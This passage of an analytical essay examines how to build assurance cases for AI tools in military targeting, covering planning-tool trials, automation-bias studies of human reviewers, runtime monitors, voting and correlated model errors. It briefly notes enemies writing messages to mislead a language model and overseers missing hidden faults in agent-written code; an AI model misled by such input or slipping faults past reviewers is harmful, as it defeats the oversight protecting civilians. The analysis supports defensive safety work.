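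This is the closest any of the military tests comes to a failure rate per demand. Each plan is one demand, and 3 percent of them failed, which is well within the SIL 1 band. But the Air Force story doesn't give the number of plans, so the strength of the result is unknown. Three failures in 100 plans would rule out a failure rate above about 8 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence. One failure in 33 would rule out only rates above about 14 percent, which is not enough to show that the tool meets SIL 1.

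The 97 percent is also the winning tool's score, so it may be partly luck. If six tools each had a true failure rate of 10 percent and produced 33 plans apiece, there would be about a 61 percent chance that at least one would score 97 percent or better. The Air Force could find out whether luck raised the score by running the winning tool again on new problems.

The test conditions also call for care in comparing the tools with people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put the crews under stress and gave them problems outside their training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, and the people forgot parts of it. The company behind the best tool had reworked all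 the spreadsheets and text beforehand so its software could read them. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The tool's score is still impressive as a result about planning, but it provides only limited evidence for an assurance case. A valid plan is one that would work, meaning that the aircraft have enough fuel and the weapon suits the target. The planners at Belgrade in 1999 had a valid plan in this sense. The experiments took the target's identity as given, so they are evidence about the choice of weapons and routes during targeting, not about whether the right people or buildings are on the list. An invalid plan can also kill civilians, for instance if a weapon loses its target in cloud and falls elsewhere, but a count of invalid plans doesn't separate these cases from ones where an aircraft would have had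 to turn back.

Newer experiments have joined several tools together. In May 2026, six companies and a military team built tools for three steps: deciding what can be done about a target, choosing a weapon, and planning the supporting forces. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team finished five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier. Henley does not report what share of the plans were valid, and Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*).

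The missing figure matters because errors accumulate along a chain. If each of three tools is right 97 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right 91 percent of the time (0.97³). Its 9 percent error rate is just inside SIL 1. The Air Force's full model of the process has 13 steps, and under the same assumptions a chain that long would be right only 67 percent of the time (0.97¹³). A later step may catch an earlier error or build on it, and only a test of the complete chain can show which happens more often.

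The problems may also become harder to score. In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund describes a move towards ambiguous situations with "no perfect answer". Such situations are more like war and probably make better training, but without correct answers to score against, evaluators will have to rely on expert opinion about which plans are good.

Even a low error rate is a practical problem when a tool works quickly. Two tools in DASH 2 each produced 6,000 plans an hour. At that rate, a tool that got 3 percent of them wrong would generate 180 bad plans an hour, or three a minute. Claude said that "for the foreseeable future" a person would have to make sure the plans were viable.

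## Experiments on human review as a safeguard

People usually defend a fast but fallible targeting tool by saying that a person makes the final decision. An assurance case treats that person as a safety layer, which needs a probability of failure on demand (PFD), here the chance that a reviewer lets a material error through. Engineers in the chemical industry already estimate how reliable human checks are, and psychologists have measured how often people follow a machine that is wrong. The engineers credit human checks with only modest reliability, and most of the failure rates that psychologists have measured are higher than the engineers' estimates.

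### How much credit engineers give a human check

Chemical plants use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which estimates risk to the nearest factor of ten. A safeguard with one "credit" fails at most one time in ten. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool for deciding whether an operator who answers an alarm deserves one credit. Its results can suggest that more credit is possible, but the tool is not designed to justify two.

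The process industry's standard, IEC 61511, is slightly stricter. In slides from 2016, Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory counts operator actions as part of a plant's basic control system. The standard allows that system a risk reduction factor of less than ten when it serves as a protection layer, which is just short of SIL 1. Some companies credit human action with no risk reduction at all, according to *LOPA and Human Reliability*, partly because a site's human error rates are hard to measure. The Process Improvement Institute (2026), a consultancy, thinks these companies are too cautious, since instruments fail too.

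*LOPA and Human Reliability* gives a layer credit only if it is independent of whatever started the accident, capable and fast enough to stop it, kept in practice, and validated. Someone reviewing a target nomination would therefore need information that did not come through the model, enough time to use it, regular training, and a record of how many errors they catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewers must have authority, meaning that they know they may overrule the system and can do so without hurting their careers. An officer whose unit is judged by the number of targets it approves does not really have that authority.

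Even one credit may be generous here. An alarm alerts the plant operator to a problem, and the operator then has to work out what to do. A wrong nomination looks like all the others, so the reviewer also has to notice the problem.

An assurance case cannot necessarily count a second reviewer as a second safeguard. If two people each miss one error in ten and their misses are unrelated, one error in 100 gets past both. But if the second person reads the same summary as the first and can see that the first approved it, the share that gets past both may be close to one in ten.

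### What people do when the advice is wrong

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which 135 people in a laboratory and 423 people online played a drone operator. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with an enemy or ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or ally. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant then judged again and chose whether to fire a missile.

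When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online. The robot's human manner explains little of this, because online participants still reversed their judgement 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine showed its verdict in a text box.

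Some reversals were corrections, so the reversal rate is not a PFD, but the laboratory figures allow a rough estimate of one. Out of 100 disagreements, about 72 people started out right and 28 wrong. Since 58 switched and 54 ended up right, about 38 must have abandoned a correct answer and 20 must have corrected a wrong one. When the robot's advice was wrong, it agreed with the 28 who started out wrong, and people almost never changed their answer when the robot agreed. Wrong advice therefore led to a wrong final answer in about 38 + 28 = 66 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for someone who ignored the robot and tossed a coin.

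The task was a memory test, and participants had no map, second source or colleague to consult. Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not resemble real military procedures and call for studies of people with relevant expertise.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds to look. Participants answered, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They switched in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the predicted switching rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Participants were members of the public who got only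 about 53 percent of the untimed practice questions right, so many had little reason to trust their own answers.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier AI trials, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials with good advice, where this mistake was impossible. In trials with wrong advice, the adjusted figures were 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public.

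The 8.3 percent figure, which by itself would just about qualify for one credit, counts only cadets who switched to a wrong answer. It leaves out cadets who misjudged the aircraft and then heard the AI agree, and they also let the error through. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice questions right. If they were as accurate under time pressure, 23 percent were wrong before any advice, and when the advice was wrong, the final answer was also wrong about 23 + 8 = 31 percent of the time.

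Both groups also failed to adopt correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, although some participants may have trusted their first answer. In air defence, this kind of error could lead an operator to miss a missile.

The best evidence on language models comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four doctors, each with 20 hours of training in AI, diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent for the others. If the errors did not affect their accuracy on the other three cases, their accuracy on the three with errors would have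 been about 62 percent.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an earlier study that gave 27 radiologists suggestions supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

The table puts these results on one scale. The first three rows are estimates calculated from the published figures.

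| Reviewers | Task | Final answer wrong when the advice was wrong | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participants (Holbrook and colleagues) | Recall a symbol | about 66% | 1.5 |
| West Point cadets (Kahn and colleagues) | Identify an aircraft | about 31% | 3.2 |
| AI-trained doctors | Diagnose a written case | about 38% | 2.6 |
| Very experienced radiologists | Rate a mammogram | 54.5% | 1.8 |
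| Inexperienced radiologists | Rate a mammogram | 80.2% | 1.2 |

None of the groups comes near a factor of ten. The participants all worked alone on difficult questions, whereas several people may work on a planned strike over several days. A real targeting staff could therefore do much better, but an assurance case needs evidence that it does.

The radiologists' first ten cases point to another problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Reviewers may therefore miss a larger share of errors when the model is better. Suppose a model errs in 5 percent of assessments and reviewers miss a fifth of those errors, so that 1 percent of assessments contain an error nobody catches. If an upgrade cuts the model's error rate to a fifth of what it was, or 1 percent, but reviewers relax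 and miss three fifths of the errors, the rate of uncaught errors falls by less than half, to 0.6 percent.

### Evidence that soldiers distrust the machine

The strongest evidence against automation bias in targeting comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a close replica of a real targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky complains, with some justice, that legal scholars have repeated the claim about automation bias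 until it sounds like fact, but also stresses that the experiment is a single study with clear limitations.

This experiment has the most realistic participants and interface of the group, and it is a reason to hesitate before applying the drone game's results to officers. It still does not provide a probability of failure on demand (PFD). Reviewers who distrust a machine may reject good and bad nominations alike, so a lower approval rate does not show that they can distinguish between them. Participants also knew that no one would die and that researchers were studying their choices.

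*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, an Australian study by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, found that labels like those of image-recognition software, right or wrong, had no detectable effect on officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. The 81 cadets controlled a remote gun and watched video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached friendly troops with a weapon or with something harmless, such as a camera. Only some of the clips had labels. The team's longer report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits this finding to fairly simple scenes in which people feel sure of what they see.

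That limit largely explains why the experiments' results differ. The Australian cadets could see the rifle for themselves, whereas the drone players had only a fading memory. Reviewers seem to resist a wrong machine when they have good information of their own, which is also what independence means in LOPA. An analyst who doesn't speak the language of an intercept lacks that information, as the drone players did.

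People also defer to other people. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 American cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser, then asked them to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war. After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 48 percent changed their answer, and the share was almost the same for robot and human advisers. When the same adviser then argued for protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 who had changed their answer changed it again. These results suggest that an officer who hears only the case for a strike will judge differently from one who also hears the case against it. The changes were not errors, because the dilemma had no right answer.

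### Reviewing a summary, or reviewing in seconds

The credit for a reviewer can be split into three parts:

share of errors caught = share of cases properly checked × share of errors the reviewer could see × share of those the reviewer finds.

Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 targets in a day, and ten reviewers work eight hours each. If a proper check takes half an hour, they can check 160 nominations, or 16 percent. Suppose also that half of all material errors cannot be detected from the model's summary, and that a proper check finds 90 percent of those that can. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that a glance catches no errors, which is slightly pessimistic.

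| Review | Errors caught | PFD | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sources, enough time | 90% | 0.10 | 10 |
| Summary only, enough time | 45% | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Original sources, time for 16 percent of cases | 14% | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Summary only, time for 16 percent of cases | 7% | 0.93 | 1.1 |

Better training can raise only the last of the three shares. Even a reviewer who never missed a visible error would catch just 8 percent of errors in the bottom row. The unit would need 63 reviewers to check all 1,000 nominations properly. If reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza are accurate, those reviews would belong in one of the bottom two rows.

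An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, describes a related problem called the triage trap, in which the system drops alternative targets before the commander can see them. In automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets but gives too much weight to the one the system ranks highest.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on detecting undersea threats. Automatic cues did not improve detection, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms.

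### Showing the sources

One remedy is to link each statement in a summary to its source document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested this on court debt cases. With an assistant that cited the case files, reviewers' accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from roughly 88 to 94 percent, and most checks took 24 to 34 percent less time. The 94 percent figure is for reviewers and the assistant together, so it does not show how many of the assistant's mistakes the reviewers caught.

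Links to sources help most when checking is easy. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying an answer is easier than working it out alone, but can otherwise increase it. An analyst can check a street name against an intercept in a minute, but the claim that a man belongs to an armed group may rest on hundreds of phone records. Links also don't help an analyst find omissions, because omitted information has no link.

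A better display can also reassure people without making them more accurate. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found an AI agent's errors faster with a new interface and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent that wrote code. They tested the code and looked at its results, but not in the way that would have revealed a hidden fault. Their detection rates varied widely between tasks, but their confidence stayed about the same. A reviewer's signature, or a log showing that someone opened the file, is therefore weak evidence that a check worked.

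### Asking for a judgement first

Another remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. However, the drone players and the aircraft spotters had all given their own answer first, so their failure rates were measured with this remedy already in place. Answering first probably works best when the reviewer has enough information to form a judgement worth defending. In targeting, that means listening to the intercept before reading the translation, which takes most of the time the model was supposed to save.

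Other prompts that ask reviewers to reflect have mixed results. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested people on AI-written plans and drafts that contained planted errors. People who had to examine a plan's assumptions judged the plan less accurately than people who had no prompt. Those who considered what-if questions did best.

Telling reviewers how often the machine errs should also help, provided the figure is right. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* concludes that such warnings make people less likely to absorb an AI's bias. In a simulation for *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers who were told that 3 percent of drafts contained errors, when 30 percent did, looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. Reviewers who knew the true rate always looked something up. These reviewers appear to have been simulated, so the result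 illustrates the danger of a wrong figure but doesn't measure it in people.

### Planting known errors

The most useful remedy for an assurance case is to plant errors and count how many of them reviewers catch, because this directly measures the probability of failure on demand (PFD). *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes a method that a military could copy. The researchers had a language model alter small details when it summarised an article, then counted how many of the false details survived in participants' own summaries.

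The formula for failure-free trials also applies here. If a unit's reviewers catch all 29 planted errors in a test, the unit can claim with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than one in ten.

Planted errors also help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors and find eight real ones in the same month, there were probably about ten real errors, two of which they missed. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted defects can make detection look better than it is, and cites research showing that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. If 1,000 assessments contain ten real errors, adding 50 planted ones makes errors almost six times as common, which may keep reviewers unusually alert. Adding ten a month would be more realistic, but the unit would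 then need three months to collect the 29 it needs, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then.

Planting errors also carries a serious practical risk, because any error the reviewer misses becomes an approved false target. The unit must remove every such target before anyone can act on it, or run the test on copies of old cases.

### Testing the whole targeting process

In *Testing the Limits* (August 2026), Sarah Shoker and Jessica Dorsey argue that militaries and AI companies are testing the wrong thing. Shoker used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey teaches international law at Utrecht University. They want tests to cover the model, its data and interface, the operators, the command structure and the tempo of operations together. A model that does well on a fixed benchmark may do badly when thousands of outputs arrive and officers have seconds for each. The United States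 has credited its systems with about 1,000 targets a day in Iran, the same pace as in the invented example above.

Shoker and Dorsey also want to shift the burden of proof from critics, who now have to show harm after a strike, to states, which would have to prove before deployment that the whole arrangement can operate within the law. Independent auditors would check both the technology and how people use it. They cite Pentagon tools for protecting civilians that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise, but they point out that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy.

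The experiments support testing reviewers under the conditions in which they will work. The same person can be a good check when given the original recording and half an hour, but almost no check when given a summary and 20 seconds. A probability of failure on demand (PFD) therefore applies only to the combination of staff, information and workload for which it was measured. A unit that measured its reviewers at 50 nominations a day could not use the result at 1,000 a day. Shereshevsky expects less deference from officers than Shoker and Dorsey expect, but also wants to see how people behave under specific conditions before anyone writes rules.

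Requiring proof before deployment is harder to defend, because no peacetime exercise reproduces fear, exhaustion or a commander demanding targets, and the existing human staff never had to pass such a test either. A military that waits for proof may go on making mistakes that the tool would have prevented. It could reduce that risk by running the model alongside the existing staff on live material for some months, with nobody acting on its output. Reviewers would check the model's target nominations at the intended pace, with errors planted among them, so the military would learn how often they miss errors before any strike depended on their review.

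## Tests of technical safeguards around a model

Ten reviewers cannot properly check 1,000 target nominations in a day, but a program can apply a simple rule to each in seconds. Engineers use such programs to assure a system when they can't assure the model inside it. In targeting, this works well for a few claims, such as that no strike will fall outside a set area, but poorly for the claim that the model has identified the right person or building, because no simple program can check that.

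Under what Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible, surround it with simpler components, and base the safety claim on the components they can verify. Under the rival "trustworthiness" perspective, they try to assure the model itself through training, tuning and testing. Engineers can avoid faults, tolerate them, or recover after a failure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider avoidance infeasible for machine learning at present, and a strike on the wrong house cannot be undone, so safety in targeting depends mainly on tolerating faults.

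*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) puts redundancy, diversity and monitoring in an argument about the whole system, separate from the argument about the model. A vendor can supply the model argument, but usually only the military knows enough about the surrounding system to write the system argument.

### Runtime monitors and the simplex arrangement

A runtime monitor is most useful when it has something safe to switch to. Engineers call this a simplex arrangement. It consists of a capable controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that hands control to the simple one when danger is near. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft flown by AI, which is safe as long as it stays inside a block of airspace, or "geofence". With invented numbers, it could work like this:

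1. The AI chooses the route and flies the aircraft at 40 metres per second.
2. Once a second, the monitor reads the position from a conventional navigation system and calculates the distance to the boundary.
3. The monitor compares this with the distance needed to turn back. The aircraft covers 40 metres before the next check and needs 200 metres to turn, and its measured position may be off by 20 metres, so the limit is 260 metres.
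4. If the boundary is closer than 260 metres, the monitor disconnects the AI, and a conventional autopilot turns the aircraft around.

Engineers can verify the monitor and the autopilot without knowing why the AI flew towards the boundary. If the AI does so once in 100 flights, and the monitor or autopilot fails once in 10,000 demands, the aircraft will leave its airspace about once in a million flights. This multiplication assumes the failures have different causes. If the AI and the monitor rely on the same satellite receiver, one bad position can send the aircraft over the boundary and keep the monitor from detecting the mistake.

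A driverless car is harder to safeguard because a monitor that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise them. That generally takes machine learning, so engineers can't verify the monitor either. Conventional emergency braking is easier to verify, but it is crude and covers only some of the ways a car can kill. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task where possible, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own track, where it doesn't need sophisticated perception.

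Checking whether a point lies inside a geofence takes only coordinates. Targeting is more like driving, because checking whether a building is a barracks requires interpreting images and reports, which is the task the military gave to the model.

### What a rule can check

The table applies four simple rules to the kinds of material error described earlier.

| Rule | Errors it can catch | Errors that get through |
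|---|---|---|
| Block any aim point close to a site on the no-strike list | A wrong address, or a missing note about a clinic, if the building is on the list | The same errors if the building is not on the list, or is listed in the wrong place |
| Block any aim point outside the assigned area | Coordinates in the wrong district; a plan that leaves out the order to stay east of the river | The wrong house inside the area |
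| Block any nomination whose latest sighting is more than a day old | A location that the target has probably left | A fresh report about the wrong man; a new report that repeats an old sighting |
| Block any statement without a matching passage in a source document | A sighting that no document mentions; a grid reference that is not in the source | Omissions, mistranslations, and a genuine passage about another man with the same name |

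These rules compare numbers, dates and strings of text. They can't determine whether the model understood a message or whether a building is still a school. They also depend on the accuracy of the lists and records they use. When the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was bombed in 1999, the databases that should have caught the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address, so even a no-strike program that worked perfectly would not have stopped the attack.

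A rule's value depends on how many errors break it, as well as on how well the software runs:

share of errors stopped = share of errors that break a rule × chance that the check works

If 30 percent of material errors break at least one rule, and the software fails once in 10,000 demands, the checks stop just under 30 percent of errors, a risk reduction factor of about 1.4. Making the software flawless would barely change this. A vendor could truthfully say that its checking software meets SIL 3 even though 70 percent of the model's material errors pass through it.

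An assurance case therefore needs separate claims. The military can make a strong claim that no output of the model will send a weapon to a site on the list, provided nobody can bypass the check, but only a weak claim about wrongful engagements as a whole. A team can easily measure the share of errors that break a rule by running the errors it found in testing through the checks and counting how many are blocked.

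False alarms are the main drawback. If the no-strike rule blocks everything within 500 metres of a protected site, it may block most nominations in a dense city, and officers will get used to overriding it. The rule then protects civilians no better than the officers' own judgement. Nuclear plants address a similar problem with three layered systems. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it when it drifts, and a verified shutdown system stops it if both fail. The limitation system makes disruptive shutdowns rarer, though Bloomfield and Rushby don't base the safety claim on it. In targeting, a second language model could similarly send doubtful nominations back early, but there is no verified shutdown system behind it that can detect a wrong target.

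Blocked outputs are useful evidence. If the rules usually block two nominations in 1,000 but block 15 in 1,000 one month, the model or its inputs have changed, and errors that break no rule have probably become more common too.

For weapons that engage without approval, Boulanin lists limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation, and adds that the system must not be able to change these limits without human control. In practice, that means putting them in separate software that the model can't alter. A limit on the type of target depends on recognising the target correctly. The other limits restrict how much harm a wrong choice can do, but they don't improve the choice. For example, a weapon that may fire twice in 20 minutes within a two-kilometre square can make at most two wrongful strikes, both inside that square. The area limit could make up almost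 the whole safety case in a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, but very little of it in a town.

An enemy may write messages meant to mislead a language model. Their wording has no effect on a rule-based program that only compares coordinates with a map, but a second language model used as a safeguard would read the same messages and might be misled too.

### Two channels that fail together

Suppose two models translate every intercept, and each makes a material error in 5 percent of them. The system accepts a translation only if the two agree, and a linguist handles the rest. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on

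0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25 percent of intercepts.

Now suppose that half of each model's errors have a shared cause, such as a bad line or a slang word that neither model has learned. Shared causes defeat both models on 2.5 percent of intercepts, and their other errors sometimes coincide by chance:

0.025 + 0.025 × 0.025 ≈ 0.0256, or about 2.6 percent.

The second model has roughly halved the error rate instead of cutting it by a factor of 20. A third model with the same causes of error would bring it down only to 2.5 percent. These figures are slightly pessimistic, because two wrong translations may differ, and the system would then refer the intercept to a linguist.

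It is hard to know how much the errors overlap. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence, although modest confidence in it is possible. Some situations are hard to interpret, and every component may fail on them together. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli found that experiments could not justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that aircraft need. For less demanding rates, a military can avoid the assumption by testing the two models as a single system. If the models never agreed on a wrong translation in about 1,200 checked intercepts, that would support a claim that they do so at most 0.25 percent of the time.

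The part that combines the channels can also fail. In 2018, an Uber driverless car killed a pedestrian in Arizona even though its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, so it never correctly predicted her path. A rule that refers every disagreement between channels to a linguist is slower than resolving them in software, but much easier to verify.

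### Experiments on independence

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities separately wrote their own versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. On a million random inputs, the programs failed together significantly more often than expected by chance. Some supporters of multi-version programming attacked the result, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how teams develop software would do little to reduce these shared faults.

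In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the entry test. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle.

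Voting still reduced failures, from 387 for the average program to 131 for the average group of three deciding by majority. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Voting did not protect against a mistake that two members of a group shared.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 language models made the same mistakes on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A military that replaces both of its models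 with more accurate ones may therefore get fewer errors, but the two models may have a larger share of their errors in common.

Later studies had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer 98.4 percent of the time, but the vote did not always select it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30 percent.

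Dissimilar models tend to share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used patterns in the ordinary writing of 38 models to estimate how different the models were from one another. Shared errors beyond chance were 48 percent lower among the most dissimilar pairs than among the most similar ones. Nobody has shown that choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

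Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests and programming. Two translators can be wrong in many more ways than two models choosing among four options, so their errors may match less often. But a misheard "not" leads both to the same wrong sentence. Without measurements on real intercepts, an assessor has no good reason to assume their errors overlap by less than half.

### A million steps without an error

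Voting has also worked on a very long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between three pegs and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system, MAKER, got every one right.

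MAKER treats each move as a separate task. A fresh call to the model receives the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the new position. The system discards answers that are too long or badly formatted and keeps sampling until one answer is three votes ahead of any other. If each sample is right with probability p, and the wrong samples all give the same answer, then a lead of k votes selects the right answer with probability

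1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.999 and k is 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion moves. The chance of any error in the whole puzzle is about 0.1 percent.

The same formula shows that voting makes a wrong answer more likely on inputs the model usually gets wrong. If the model is right 40 percent of the time on some input, requiring a three-vote lead selects the right answer 23 percent of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead selects it less than 2 percent of the time.

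Several properties of the puzzle kept p high. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Each step was tiny, and the prompt contained everything the model needed. Each step had one right answer under that strategy, in a fixed format, so a program could count matching votes. Errors were nearly independent between runs. When the researchers ran 10,000 sampled steps twice, no step went wrong both times. Even so, a few steps in the full puzzle had much higher error rates for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

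Translating an intercept has few of these properties. Two good translations may use different words, so a program can't just count matches. If the model doesn't know a dialect word, every copy will get it wrong. There is also no agreed method for deciding in small steps whether a man belongs to an armed group. Some smaller jobs qualify, such as copying a grid reference from a report into a form. Voting could remove nearly all the random slips there, but it wouldn't correct errors in the report itself.

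### Declining to answer

A system can also make fewer errors by answering fewer questions. In the October 2026 scores on the Artificial Analysis quiz, Gemini 4 Carbon declined far more often than Claude Fable 5.1 and gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also nine fewer right ones. This comparison is only a rough guide to the trade-off, because the two models also differ in knowledge. A better test would run one model at several levels of caution and record its errors and refusals at each.

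Declining works best when a simple measurement predicts errors. In the earlier invented example, a model made material errors in 0.1 percent of clear recordings and 5 percent of noisy ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 calls are noisy.

| Policy | Calls translated by the model | Expected material errors | Calls left for linguists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate everything | 1,000 | 20.6 | 0 |
| Decline noisy calls | 600 | 0.6 | 400 |

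Conventional software can measure noise, so engineers could verify a guard that checks for it. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar design for driverless cars, with separate guards for narrow driving conditions and a verified detector that recognises which condition applies. A guard that recognises unfamiliar dialects would probably need machine learning, which would make it much harder to assure.

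MAKER discards long answers, a rule that also rests on a simple measurement. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in 1,000 for shorter ones. Long answers were rare, so the rule discarded few answers. MAKER also reports that a program that repaired badly formatted answers let through more cases in which the first two votes were both wrong. Developers often add such repairs for convenience, but in a targeting tool they could hide a sign that an answer is wrong.

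The model's own consistency is a weaker signal. A team could run each prompt several times and decline whenever the answers differ, but this misses errors that the model repeats. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models had all answered. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to be highly confident, and all four models in the comparison got six of the questions wrong. The sample is small, but neither a repeat run nor a second model would have flagged these errors.

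Analysts also have to handle the cases that the model declines. If it declines 37 percent of 1,000 assessments and each takes an analyst half an hour, that is 185 hours of work. A busy unit will be tempted to lower the threshold, so the assurance case should set the threshold in advance and record any change.

### Checking sources and restricting the output

A language model that answers from supplied documents has less opportunity to introduce false material from its training. It can still misread the documents, and the retrieval software may fetch the wrong ones. If the model must attach a document number and an exact quotation to every statement, a program can check part of the result. The program rejects any statement whose quotation is not in the cited document, then compares any numbers, dates and coordinates in the remaining statements with those in their quotations.

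Checking a summary's quotations against its source would catch most simple fabrications, but the source may also be machine-generated. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper sometimes adds phrases that nobody spoke. If one of these ends up in the transcript of a call, a summary can quote it accurately and pass the check. Someone who suspects this has to go back to the recording.

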